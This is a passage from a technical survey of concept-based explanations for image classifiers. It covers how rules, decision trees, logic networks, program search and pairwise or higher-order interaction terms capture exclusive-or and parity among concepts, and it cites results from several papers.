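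Rules that build on intermediate results avoid this growth. A chain of rules can first compute "exactly one of A and B", then combine the result with C in the same way, and so on. For ten concepts, this takes nine steps with two ANDs each. A decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches can rejoin, needs 19 tests. These explanations are short, but their intermediate concepts, such as "an odd number of the first six concepts are present", mean little to a reader.

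### Neurons that respond to absent concepts

Both ANDs in the XOR rule contain a "not", so an explanation that lists only what is visible in an image leaves out half of each condition. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied whether image networks use such conditions. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation.

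A neuron can respond to the absence of a concept if it has a negative weight on that concept and positive input from another source. For example, ReLU(bed − sofa) equals 1 for a room with a bed and no sofa, and 0 for the other three combinations. Adding ReLU(sofa − bed) gives XOR.

Hesse and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron or channel in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the neuron least. The average activations were:

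| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Random patches had little effect, so the large drops did not come merely from disturbing the image. A patch need not match a single concept that people can name, but the examples suggest that the network may make fine distinctions partly by ruling out similar breeds. For instance, one channel that was important for recognising Border Collies responded negatively to patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

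Standard saliency maps miss the effects of absent features because a photograph of a Border Collie contains no Leonberger to highlight. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute the map for "Border Collie" on images of other classes, where the features that lower the "Border Collie" score are present and receive negative values.

The omission has practical consequences. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign example contained a colourful patch. A standard correction penalised the network for using the patch as evidence of "benign". When the patches appeared on malignant lesions instead, the corrected network still classified only 17% of those lesions correctly, because it treated a missing patch as evidence of "malignant". Penalising this inference as well raised the figure to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy rose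 from 77% to 81%, matching a network trained on unbiased data.

### A tree fitted to the network's outputs

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili use a decision tree to show how concepts combine inside a trained network. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and keep only the concepts that their non-linear concept classifiers detect accurately there.
2. Run a set of typical, unlabelled images through the network and the concept classifiers.
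3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's class from the concept classifiers' outputs.
4. Read each leaf as a compound concept, made up of all the conditions on the path to it.

The tree is fitted to the network's answers, including its mistakes, rather than to the true labels. In a simple example with the class "red zero", the tree tests for "red" and "zero" and shows that both are necessary. An analyst can also collect examples of a compound concept and measure whether it is necessary or sufficient for the class, as with any other concept.

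Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili applied the method to a network that recognises 365 kinds of places. Their tree for "zen garden" shows which combinations of objects lead to that class and which objects prevent it. They also fitted one tree to all the classes, but it was too large to print in full.

Their medical example is a ResNet-18 network that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 4. They used 16,249 images with labelled clinical concepts, converted each concept score to yes or no, and merged neighbouring leaves with the same grade. In the resulting tree, the presence of a concept usually leads to a higher grade, which matches medical expectations. A weighted sum with positive weights would produce the same pattern without a tree.

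Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili explain that the method's faithfulness depends on how accurate the concept classifiers and the tree are. If the tree often disagrees with the network, the network probably uses information that the listed concepts lack. But they do not report how often either tree agrees with its network, so a reader cannot tell how much of the networks' behaviour the trees capture. They motivate the method with XOR and the two pairs of symptoms but do not test it on either rule.

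### Why a tree can miss exclusive-or

Standard tree-building algorithms such as CART have difficulty with XOR because they are greedy, choosing at each node the test that best separates the classes immediately. When rooms with only a bed, only a sofa, both or neither are equally common, knowing whether a room has one of the objects doesn't help predict its class. Testing for a bed first therefore appears useless, even though testing for a sofa next would separate the classes perfectly.

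In a finite sample, some irrelevant concept will usually separate the classes slightly better than the relevant ones by chance. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) shows a greedy algorithm choosing a noise feature in this way on XOR data, while a search that looks two tests ahead finds the rule. If the first choice is effectively random among 20 concepts, it will be the bed or the sofa only one time in ten.

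The problem also occurs without irrelevant features if the inputs are continuous. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) considers points in a square, where each point's class is the XOR of "right half" and "top half". The greedy algorithm makes its first cut at a random position and its second at the midpoint of the other axis. Forcing the first cut to the midpoint gives a tree with no errors.

More data or more trees may not be enough for greedy decision trees to learn XOR. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error of greedy trees for XOR when there are many irrelevant features, and a similar bound for ensembles that average many such trees.

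The usual fix for greedy tree-building is to search further ahead. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) presents an algorithm that judges each possible first test by how well a greedy tree would do after it. The paper proves that on some data this algorithm is almost always right, while a purely greedy tree does barely better than guessing. For the XOR of bed and sofa, once the tree has tested for a bed, the greedy step chooses the sofa test. Parity over three concepts needs a longer search, because no concept helps until the other two are known.

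The difficulty also depends on how common the concepts are. If beds and sofas each appear independently in 10% of images, the answer is "yes" for 90% of rooms with a bed and 10% of rooms without one. A greedy tree then tests for one of them first and can find the exception for rooms with both, if the sample contains enough of those rooms. So a greedy tree can work well on the same data that let a linear rule for OR reach 99% accuracy.

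### A separate rule for each image

Another approach is to make the classifier itself follow a rule. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a new AND rule for each input. It represents each concept by both a truth degree between 0 and 1 and an embedding, a vector that can hold more detailed information. Small neural networks build the rule from the embeddings, and the model then applies it to the truth degrees.

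Suppose a photograph has truth degrees of 0.9 for "bed", 0.2 for "sofa" and 0.7 for "lamp", and the class is "exactly one of bed and sofa".

1. **Polarity.** One network decides whether each concept should appear as it is or with a "not". Here it leaves "bed" as it is and negates "sofa", which turns the sofa's 0.2 into 0.8.
2. **Relevance.** Another network decides which concepts belong in the rule. It keeps "bed" and "sofa" and drops "lamp". Concepts compete for relevance, which keeps rules short.
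3. **Execution.** The rule is now "bed and not sofa". In the version of fuzzy logic that Barbiero and colleagues use, the truth of an AND is the smallest truth degree among its parts, so the result is 0.8.

As a formula, if $\ell_i$ is the truth degree of concept $i$ after any negation and $\psi_i$ is its relevance, the output is

$$\hat y = \min_i \max(1 - \psi_i,\ \ell_i).$$

An irrelevant concept has $\psi_i = 0$, so its term equals 1 and cannot lower the minimum. These operations allow gradient-based training, so the model can learn from examples how to generate rules.

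Each rule combines its conditions only with AND, so the model represents XOR by using "bed and not sofa" for some images and "sofa and not bed" for others. The explanation shows exactly which conditions the model checked for an image, but not why the networks selected them.

Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 random points with two yes/no concepts and their XOR as the label. The model found the correct AND rule for each of the four combinations. Read as strict yes/no logic, the rules disagreed with the model's own output in at most 0.02% of cases. One apparent mistake was due to a wrong label in the data, and the rule was correct.

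They then tested how easily changing the concepts reversed each model's answer. They inverted concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and recorded the model's confidence. The faster confidence falls, the smaller the area under the resulting curve. If the answer is the XOR of two concepts, inverting either one should reverse it.

| Model | Area on XOR data |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.339 |
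| Deep Concept Reasoner | 0.344 |
| XGBoost | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression | 0.992 |

Logistic regression, a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, barely reacted. This fits the near-zero weights that a linear model learns from balanced XOR data. The results for the tree and the Deep Concept Reasoner differ by far less than the uncertainty of about 0.5 in each result.

A decision tree therefore did as well on this test as the more complex model, and both produced rules with two concepts. But the dataset contained no irrelevant concepts, so it did not test the main weakness of greedy trees. The Deep Concept Reasoner's largest gains in predictive performance over interpretable models came on other datasets, where the embeddings held information that the truth degrees lacked.

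### Combining the rules

Because a rule for one image does not describe the whole model, Barbiero and colleagues join the rules from all the training images in a class with "or" to get a rule for that class. They tried this on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. For the sum 17, they got the correct rule, "(9 and 8) or (8 and 9)". Across all sums, only one rule was wrong, giving 8 as the sum of 3 and 6. It was easy to spot because it came from only one of 10,000 image pairs.

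Combining rules can also create errors that none of them has alone. Suppose the model drops "not sofa" as irrelevant for an image of a room with only a bed, and drops "not bed" for an image of a room with only a sofa. The remaining rules, "bed" and "sofa", each give the right answer for their own image, but combining them gives "bed or sofa", which wrongly accepts rooms with both. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the combined rule may not match the model's exact reasoning.

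The same risk affects an earlier approach, introduced in *Logic Explained Networks* (2021), in which neural networks predict classes from concepts and also produce logical formulas. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies these networks to images of tissue. It joins the formulas for single images with "or" to explain each class, and removes weak connections to keep the formulas short. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) describes a first layer that extracts formulas in disjunctive normal form and can encourage the network to use few concepts. Short formulas are easier to read, but removing a condition such as "not sofa" can turn XOR into OR.

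Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, respond to this objection with a fixed set of rules. Their model learns a limited number of AND rules during training. For each image, a neural network selects one rule, and the model applies it to the predicted concepts. Users can read all the rules before deploying the model. They can also add their own rules and prevent a rule from using a particular concept.

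With the two rules for XOR, the model's behaviour is

$$\text{yes} \iff (s_1 \land \text{bed} \land \neg\,\text{sofa}) \lor (s_2 \land \text{sofa} \land \neg\,\text{bed}),$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", $\neg$ means "not", and exactly one of $s_1$ and $s_2$ is true, depending on which rule the network selects. Standard verification software can prove facts about this formula that hold for every possible selection. For example, the model will never accept a room in which it detects both a bed and a sofa.

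The guarantee holds in only one direction. In a room with only a bed, the network might select the sofa rule, and the model would then wrongly answer "no". Checking the rulebook cannot exclude this error, because the selection is not part of the rules.

In an extreme case, the choice of rule alone can determine the answer. Debot and colleagues prove that a model can give any answer to any image by choosing among just three rules, "always yes", "all concepts present" and "all concepts absent". To answer "no", it selects whichever of the last two rules is false for that image. Such a model could be as accurate as any neural network, but its rules would not explain its answers. They therefore train each rule to resemble the concept patterns of the positive examples for which the model selects it.

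*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the rulebook so that rules can predict concepts as well as classes. Software can then verify constraints between concepts, for example that the model never predicts "black wings" and "white wings" together.

### Networks made of AND and OR units

Neural logic networks use AND and OR units throughout, which avoids a hidden selection step. Perreault and colleagues build theirs from the noisy-AND and noisy-OR formulas and add negative weights. In an AND unit, the size of a negative weight is the probability that the concept must be absent.

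A single unit cannot compute XOR because each concept has only one weight in it. XOR can be computed by joining two AND units, with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with an OR unit. For a photograph with scores of 0.9 for "bed" and 0.2 for "sofa", the AND units give 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 and (1 − 0.9) × 0.2 = 0.02. The OR unit combines these into 1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.02), or about 0.73.

Perreault and colleagues show the benefit with tic-tac-toe. Their network recovered the rules of the game exactly from finished boards labelled by whether X had won. An earlier model with AND and OR units but a linear output layer spread the same information over many units, so its rules were harder to read.

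These networks are hard to train because gradients can become very small as they pass through the AND and OR formulas, which slows or stops learning. Perreault and colleagues use a modified training procedure that resets rules after each pass through the data. They tested the method on tables of data and on networks of yes/no variables, where the inputs already have names. With photographs, a separate model would have to detect the concepts first.

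### Minimal sets of concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines two other kinds of logical explanation. Each is a minimal set of concepts, meaning that no concept in the set is superfluous. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that guarantees the prediction, whichever of the other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure can change the prediction.

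For a room with both a bed and a sofa, the definitions give:

| Rule | Answer | Abductive sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Yes | {bed, sofa} | {bed}, {sofa} |
| OR | Yes | {bed}, {sofa} | {bed, sofa} |
| XOR | No | {bed, sofa} | {bed}, {sofa} |

The sets distinguish AND from OR, but Shapley values measured from an empty room do not. Under XOR, the sets show that removing either object changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The same sets would also fit the rule "not both", which differs from XOR only in rooms with neither object.

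To find these sets in a real network, Canizales and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They take concept directions from CLIP's text encoder, map the network's activations into CLIP's space, remove the directions of the concepts they want to erase, and map the result back. Both maps are linear. The final part of the network then makes a new prediction. The method combines concepts logically but still relies on linear directions to represent them.

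Fully checking whether a set of concepts is enough for a prediction would require testing every pattern of erasures among the remaining concepts. This is impossible with 300 concepts, so Canizales and colleagues assume that the final part of the network is monotonic, meaning that once some concepts are enough for the prediction, restoring another never changes the prediction. They then need only one test, in which they erase all the remaining concepts at once. They report evidence that the assumption suits the networks they studied.

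XOR violates this assumption. In the room with both objects, erasing both leaves the answer at "no". By the quick test, the empty set is therefore sufficient, which would mean that neither object matters. But erasing only the bed or only the sofa changes the answer. The method would report two incompatible explanations, and an analyst could treat this conflict as a sign of an interaction.

Erasing concepts also cannot show the effect of adding one. In a room with only a bed, erasing "bed" reverses the answer. Adding a sofa would reverse it too, but no erasure shows this. Some of the sets that Canizales and colleagues found contain concepts with negative scores, such as "countryside" for a picture of a ship. Erasing a negative score makes it neutral, which is not the same as adding the concept to the scene.

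A single image can also have an overwhelming number of explanations. For photographs that a ResNet-18 correctly classified as cars, one version of the search found an average of about 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive sets per image. Canizales and colleagues counted how often each set recurred across images and found that a few short sets covered most of the images. Some sets show that the model relies on the background. In some images, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the model to predict "ship", and "forest" alone was sufficient for "deer".

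### Programs that combine visual concepts

The most flexible rules are short computer programs. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, use a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to recognise concepts and a separate search to combine them. The method receives a few images that follow a hidden rule and a few that do not, and works in three stages:

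1. The vision-language model proposes objects, properties and actions that might matter, such as "cake", "colourful" or "holding".
2. The method builds a small programming language from these concepts, with functions for detecting and counting them and the operators AND, OR and NOT.
3. A search looks for the program that classifies the most example images correctly. It resolves ties in favour of the program that is more probable under the language's grammar, which gives more weight to concepts common in the positive examples.

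This method explains a set of labelled images, whereas the other methods in this section explain a trained classifier. One of its test collections, COCOLogic, includes the rule "dog XOR car", which a program can express as "(dog and not car) or (car and not dog)".

Wüst and colleagues compared five vision-language models with and without the program search. On COCOLogic's ten rules, three models improved by 5 to 10 percentage points and two got worse. InternVL3-8B rose from 71.5% to 81.0%, while Kimi-VL fell from 77.9% to 70.1%. On computer-generated scenes with rules such as "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere", all five improved, by 16 to 40 points. The COCOLogic scores are averages over all ten rules, so they do not show how well the method handles XOR.

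The failures came mostly from errors in recognition. Kimi-VL produced badly formed descriptions for about 13% of the COCOLogic images, and several models left out the size of objects even when the rule depended on it. Accuracy improved substantially when Wüst and colleagues added functions that query size directly. They also point out that a program at least lets a user trace a mistake to a particular image and description.

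Any explanation built on detected concepts is vulnerable to such errors, and XOR is especially sensitive because every wrong concept reverses the answer. If each detector is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the XOR of two concepts is right when both detectors are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. For parity over $n$ concepts with detector accuracy $p$, the accuracy is

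$$\tfrac12\left[1 + (2p-1)^n\right],$$

which falls to 66% for five concepts and 55% for ten. An AND is often more forgiving, because an error about one concept has no effect if the detectors correctly find another one missing.

When a rule language includes XOR, a program search can produce a rule that uses XOR even though the true rule does not. In one task, the true rule was the small metal cube and sphere, but the program search with Qwen3-VL fit 19 of its 20 example images with "red object XOR not gold metallic cylinder". Wüst and colleagues removed "red" and "gold" from the available properties, and accuracy on the computer-generated scenes rose by 13.3%. They were able to make this correction because they could read the program and knew that colour was irrelevant.

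## Explanations with interaction terms between concepts

Instead of replacing the weighted sum with rules, an explanation can keep the sum and add a term for each pair of concepts:

$$f = w_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, c_i c_j.$$

For yes/no concepts, the product $c_i c_j$ is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 for "bed" ($a$), 1 for "sofa" ($b$) and −2 for the pair, the formula becomes $a + b - 2ab$, which equals XOR exactly, so it needs no cut-off. The explanation of a room with both objects then lists +1 for the bed, +1 for the sofa and −2 for the pair. The rule for two pairs of symptoms, "(A and B) or (C and D)", needs only the products AB and CD and a cut-off of 0.5.

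The drawback of interaction terms is their number, because $n$ concepts form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, the 112 bird attributes of Koh and colleagues form 6,216, and the 660 visual concepts of Zhou and colleagues form 217,470. Each class needs its own weight for every pair.

### Finding the pairs that matter

A common model of this kind is the generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It replaces the weights with functions:

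$$f = w_0 + \sum_i h_i(c_i) + \sum_{j<k} h_{jk}(c_j, c_k).$$

Each $h_i$ can be any curve, so a GA2M can represent a "bed" concept whose contribution stops rising once its score passes 0.75. Each $h_{jk}$ is a surface over two concept scores, which an analyst can plot. For two yes/no concepts, this surface is a table of four numbers, and the model can then express the same outputs as the formula with products.

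Zhang and colleagues explain that most such models stop at pairs because the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the number of concepts per term. One search method, FAST, first fits the single-concept functions and then adds pairs one at a time, each time choosing the pair that most reduces the remaining error. On balanced XOR data, the single-concept functions are flat, so the first step explains none of the pattern, and adding the pair of bed and sofa in the second step removes all the error. FAST can therefore find an XOR that a greedy decision tree would miss.

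Other methods save time by considering a pair only if both members have effects of their own. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, call this restriction popular. On balanced XOR data, such a method would never consider the pair of bed and sofa.

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, include every pair but make the pairs share parameters. Their model, SPAM, computes a small number $r$ of weighted sums of the concepts and squares each one:

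$$f = b + u_0 \cdot c + \sum_{l=1}^{r} \lambda_l\,(u_l \cdot c)^2.$$

Squaring a weighted sum produces a product for every pair of concepts in it. XOR needs only one square, because $(a - b)^2 = a + b - 2ab$ when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1. The number of parameters grows with $rn$ instead of $n^2$, but an analyst can still calculate the weight of any pair of concepts $i$ and $j$ as $2\sum_l \lambda_l u_{li} u_{lj}$. To reduce the number of parameters further, all classes share the vectors $u_l$ in the squared terms, and each class has its own values of $\lambda_l$.

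SPAM also takes the square root of each concept score before it forms the pairs. Scores of 0.5 and 0.6 then give a product of about 0.55 instead of 0.3, which keeps the pair terms on the same scale as the single concepts. Taking the square root doesn't change scores of 0 and 1.

### What pairs add to a concept bottleneck model

Dubey and colleagues measured the benefit of interactions by changing only the head of a concept bottleneck model, while the same network predicted the concepts each time. Two datasets used 278 bird attributes, and the third used 2,618 properties of household objects. The scores are percentages of accuracy for the birds and of mean average precision (a standard score for object detection) for the household objects.

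| Head | 200 bird species | 1,486 bird species | Household objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5 | 39.3 | 19.2 |
| One curve per concept, no pairs | 76.3 | 41.9 | 20.6 |
| Linear, plus a weight for every pair | 76.2 | 42.9 | 21.9 |
| SPAM with pairs | 77.9 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
| SPAM with pairs and triples | 77.4 | 46.8 | 23.7 |
| Deep neural network | 76.8 | 45.8 | 23.8 |

Adding interaction terms for pairs of concepts raised accuracy over the linear head by 3.4 points on the smaller bird dataset and 6.7 points on the larger one, enough to match a deep network. Adding terms for triples raised accuracy by less than one point at best and slightly lowered it on the smaller dataset.

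The head with a separate weight for every pair can represent nearly the same functions as SPAM, but it did worse on all three datasets. With 278 attributes, it has 38,503 pair weights for each species, and the smaller bird dataset has only 5,994 training images, so part of SPAM's advantage probably comes from having fewer parameters to fit. The gain doesn't prove that bird species follow rules with interactions, because the heads received predicted concept scores and a pair term might help by correcting for a concept that the network often gets wrong.

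When Dubey and colleagues added a penalty that pushed weights to zero, 6% of the possible concept pairs were enough for competitive accuracy on the smaller bird dataset. That is still about 2,300 pairs, which is too many to read, but an explanation of a single image needs to list only the largest contributions.

Dubey and colleagues tested explanations of this length on online workers. After studying eight examples, participants saw only the seven largest contributions for a new image and guessed which of two bird species the model had predicted. They were right 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with a linear model and 65% with LIME, which fits a linear surrogate to a deep network around one input. The advantage over the linear model is modest, and the analysis kept only participants whose first answer was correct. About three of SPAM's seven terms were pairs, which did not make the explanations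 harder to use, but listing more than seven terms did, for both SPAM and LIME.

**Fetal ultrasound.** Products of concepts have also been added as inputs to a classifier that was already non-linear. *I saw, I conceived, I concluded* (Lin, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that decides whether an ultrasound image shows a standard view of the fetal head, abdomen or femur, or of the mother's cervix. The model outlines the organs, predicts 27 concepts such as "the femur fills more than half of the image", and then chooses among eight classes. AND terms suit this task because a standard view has to meet several criteria at once.

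A small network gives each yes/no concept a weight $\omega_i$ of zero or more, and the model combines all the pairs into one number:

$$\bar c = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \omega_i \omega_j\, \hat c_i \hat c_j}{\sum_{i \ne j} \omega_i \omega_j},$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$. If the concepts are independent, $\hat c_i \hat c_j$ is the probability that both are present. The square root of $\bar c$ joins the 27 concept scores as an input to an MLP. Unlike a GA2M, this model does not keep the contribution of each pair separate.

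Removing the interaction module lowered accuracy averaged over the eight classes from 66.5% to 65.1%, and overall accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. These differences are no larger than the variation between the ten random splits of the data. The comparison is also a weak test of the value of interactions, because the remaining MLP can compute interactions by itself.

*Traffic-CBM* (Jin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a true GA2M head, with 18 concepts and therefore 153 pairs, to identify the application or website behind encrypted internet traffic. Its concepts are looser than "bed" or "striped". No one labels them, and a small network computes each one as a number from a fixed group of measurements, such as the time between data packets.

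On one dataset, several pairs had larger average effects than many single concepts. Many of the strongest pairs combined the contents of the fourth packet with another concept, such as timing. Jin and colleagues did not test a head without pairs, so the effect of removing them is unknown. They also replaced the GA2M with an MLP, which can model interactions among any number of concepts. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.960 to 0.963 on that dataset and from 0.722 to 0.766 on a harder one. The difference may come from interactions among three or more concepts, or from the MLP being easier to train.

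### Moving weight between concepts and pairs

The fourth packet also had one of the strongest single effects in Traffic-CBM, so the ranking of pairs is hard to interpret. A function $h_{jk}$ can include part of the effect of $c_j$ alone, so the same model can be written with strong pairs and weak single concepts, or the reverse, without changing its predictions.

Lengerich and colleagues solve this problem by letting a pair keep only what its members cannot explain separately. Take a GA2M for "bed and sofa" that puts everything in the pair's table:

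| | No sofa | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| **No bed** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bed** | 0 | 1 |

If the four kinds of room are equally common, purification takes two steps:

1. The "bed" row averages 1/2. Moving this amount into the bed's own effect leaves −1/2 and 1/2 in the row.
2. The "no sofa" column now averages −1/4 and the "sofa" column averages 1/4. Moving these amounts into the sofa's own effect leaves 1/4 in the two cells where the concepts agree and −1/4 in the two where they differ.

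Every row and column now averages zero, and the model's predictions are unchanged. Statisticians call the result a functional ANOVA decomposition. Applying the same steps to OR leaves −1/4 where the concepts agree and 1/4 where they differ. AND and OR therefore contain the same XOR pattern with opposite signs, plus effects of the single concepts.

The choice can matter a great deal. In one model of Californian house prices, the interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which had come from the separate influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco on the two coordinates.

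Purification depends on how common each combination of concepts is. If B appears independently of A in a share $p$ of images, the purified effect of adding A under XOR is $1 - 2p$, the same as the least-squares weight in the earlier example of rare concepts. The claim that the bed matters on its own therefore describes the dataset as well as the classifier.

The formula with products has one solution once the coding of the concepts is fixed, but the coding itself changes the weights. The table gives the exact formula for each rule when "absent" and "present" are 0 and 1, and when they are −1 and +1:

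| Rule | Coded 0 and 1 | Coded −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $ab$ | $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 a + \tfrac14 b + \tfrac14 ab$ |
| OR | $a + b - ab$ | $\tfrac34 + \tfrac14 a + \tfrac14 b - \tfrac14 ab$ |
| XOR | $a + b - 2ab$ | $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 ab$ |

Under XOR, "bed" has a weight of 1 when concepts are coded as 0 and 1, and a weight of 0 when they are coded as −1 and +1. Both weights are correct, but they measure different things. In the first coding, a concept's weight is its effect when the other concept is absent. In the second, it is half the average of its effects with and without the other concept, and for XOR those two effects cancel. Changing from the first coding to the second divides the pair's weight by four but keeps its sign, so for two concepts it is the more stable part of the explanation.

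### Correlated concepts

Neither coding nor purification helps if the data lack one of the four combinations of two concepts, because the formula has four coefficients to determine: a constant, a weight for each concept and a weight for the pair. If beds and sofas never appear together, the product $ab$ is zero in every image, and any pair weight fits equally well. If every room with a sofa also has a lamp, "sofa" and "sofa and lamp" have the same value in every image, so any split of the weight between them fits equally well.

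Strong correlation causes trouble even when no combination is missing. Zhang and colleagues give the example

$$f = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. For inputs of 0 and 1, the minimum is AND. Each input's own term slopes downwards, but the formula is also equal to

$$f = 0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - \tfrac12|x_1 - x_2|.$$

When the inputs are nearly equal, the last term is small, and a model without interactions can fit the data well with two upward slopes. An explanation of that model would then show both inputs raising the output. Zhang and colleagues tested a penalty that makes the fitted curves less correlated, but the curves still depended on each other non-linearly. When several models fit about equally well, Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts a range of these models instead of a single explanation.

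With a trained classifier, an analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by creating the missing inputs. For example, the head of a concept bottleneck model produces an output for any combination of concept scores, including a bed with a sofa. These outputs show what the head computes, but they may be arbitrary for combinations outside the training data.

### Interactions among three or more concepts

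The interaction contrast for two concepts extends to any set of variables. Let $v(T)$ be the model's output when an analyst keeps the variables in $T$ and masks the others, replacing them with neutral values. The Harsanyi interaction of a set $S$, also known as its Möbius transform, is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. For a pair this is the interaction contrast. As Li and Zhang (2023) explain in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, these are the only values that add up to the model's output for every masked version of the input:

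$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I(S).$$

Each $I(S)$ acts as an AND term, because it contributes only when all the variables in $S$ are present. With yes/no concepts coded as 0 and 1, $I(S)$ is the weight on the product of the concepts in $S$.

Take three-way parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of three concepts are present. The outputs for zero, one, two and three concepts are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so

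- a single concept has $I = 1 - 0 = 1$;
- a pair has $I = 0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$;
- the triple has $I = 1 - (0 + 0 + 0) + (1 + 1 + 1) - 0 = 4$.

With all three concepts present, the total is $3(1) + 3(-2) + 4 = 1$, which is correct. Without the three-way term, it would be −3. Refitting the model without that term does not fix the problem. If the concepts are coded as −1 and +1, parity is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 abc$, and when all eight combinations are equally common, $abc$ is uncorrelated with every single concept and every product of two concepts. The best pairwise model by least squares therefore predicts 1/2 for every input. A pairwise score with a cut-off can classify seven of the eight combinations correctly, for example by accepting inputs with exactly one concept, but by Minsky and Papert's theorem it cannot classify all eight correctly.

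### Shapley interaction indices

A Harsanyi explanation can have up to $2^n$ terms, so other measures fold the larger interactions into smaller ones. The ordinary Shapley value does this completely: it divides each $I(S)$ equally among the members of $S$. The Shapley interaction index also assigns a value to each set, but treats the set as a single player when it divides up larger interactions:

$$I^{\text{Shapley}}(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus T} \frac{1}{|S| + 1}\, I(S \cup T),$$

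where $N$ is the set of all variables. The Shapley–Taylor index instead sets a maximum order $k$. It leaves interactions below that order unchanged and divides the larger ones among their subsets of size $k$. For three-way parity with all concepts present, the results are:

| Set | Harsanyi | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two concepts | −2 | 0 | −2/3 |
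| Three concepts | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair because it averages the pair's contrast over contexts, and that contrast is −2 without the third concept and +2 with it. A reader who looked only at pairs would conclude that no two concepts interact. The Shapley–Taylor values add up to the model's output, $3(1) + 3(-2/3) = 1$, but they make a three-way interaction look like three pairwise ones.

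### Adding OR terms

AND terms describe some simple rules very inefficiently. The OR of $n$ concepts is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - c_i),$$

and multiplying this out gives a term of +1 or −1 for every non-empty set of concepts. That makes $2^n - 1$ terms, or 1,023 for ten concepts, to express "at least one is present".

Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University therefore adds OR terms, which count when at least one variable in their set is present. Li and Zhang define them as

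$$I^{\text{OR}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N \setminus T)$$

for a non-empty set $S$. This is the AND formula with "keep" and "mask" exchanged. The OR of ten concepts now needs only one term, but an AND of ten would need 1,023 OR terms. Li and Zhang use both kinds. They split the output into an AND part and an OR part, and choose the split that makes the sum of the absolute values of all the terms as small as possible. To shorten the explanation further, they allow small errors, typically up to 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs.

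For XOR, the shortest split is easy to read:

$$\text{XOR} = (a \text{ or } b) - (a \text{ and } b).$$

The absolute values of its weights add up to 2, compared with 4 for $a + b - 2ab$. Three-way parity needs a total of at least 7, and several explanations achieve this. One is $2\,(\text{any}) + 2\,(\text{all}) - a - b - c$, where "any" is the OR of the three concepts and "all" is their AND. Another adds "any" to three times "all" and subtracts the AND of each pair. Both are exact, so minimizing this total does not always determine which interactions an explanation contains.

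### Evidence that few interactions matter

The usefulness of these explanations depends on trained networks having few large interactions. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, tested this on networks that classified tabular data, images and three-dimensional shapes. They called an interaction salient if it was more than 5% of the size of the largest one for the same input. Each input had only about 20 to 80 salient interactions, and the rest had little effect.

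This is an empirical finding about particular networks, and not every rule has the property. Under ten-way parity, an interaction among $k$ concepts has size $2^{k-1}$, and 386 of the 1,023 interactions would pass the 5% test. The counts should also be compared with the number of possible sets. The shapes had eight to ten parts, which gives 256 to 1,024 possible sets, so 80 salient ones would be 8% to 31% of the total. Many interactions just below the threshold could also add up to a large effect.

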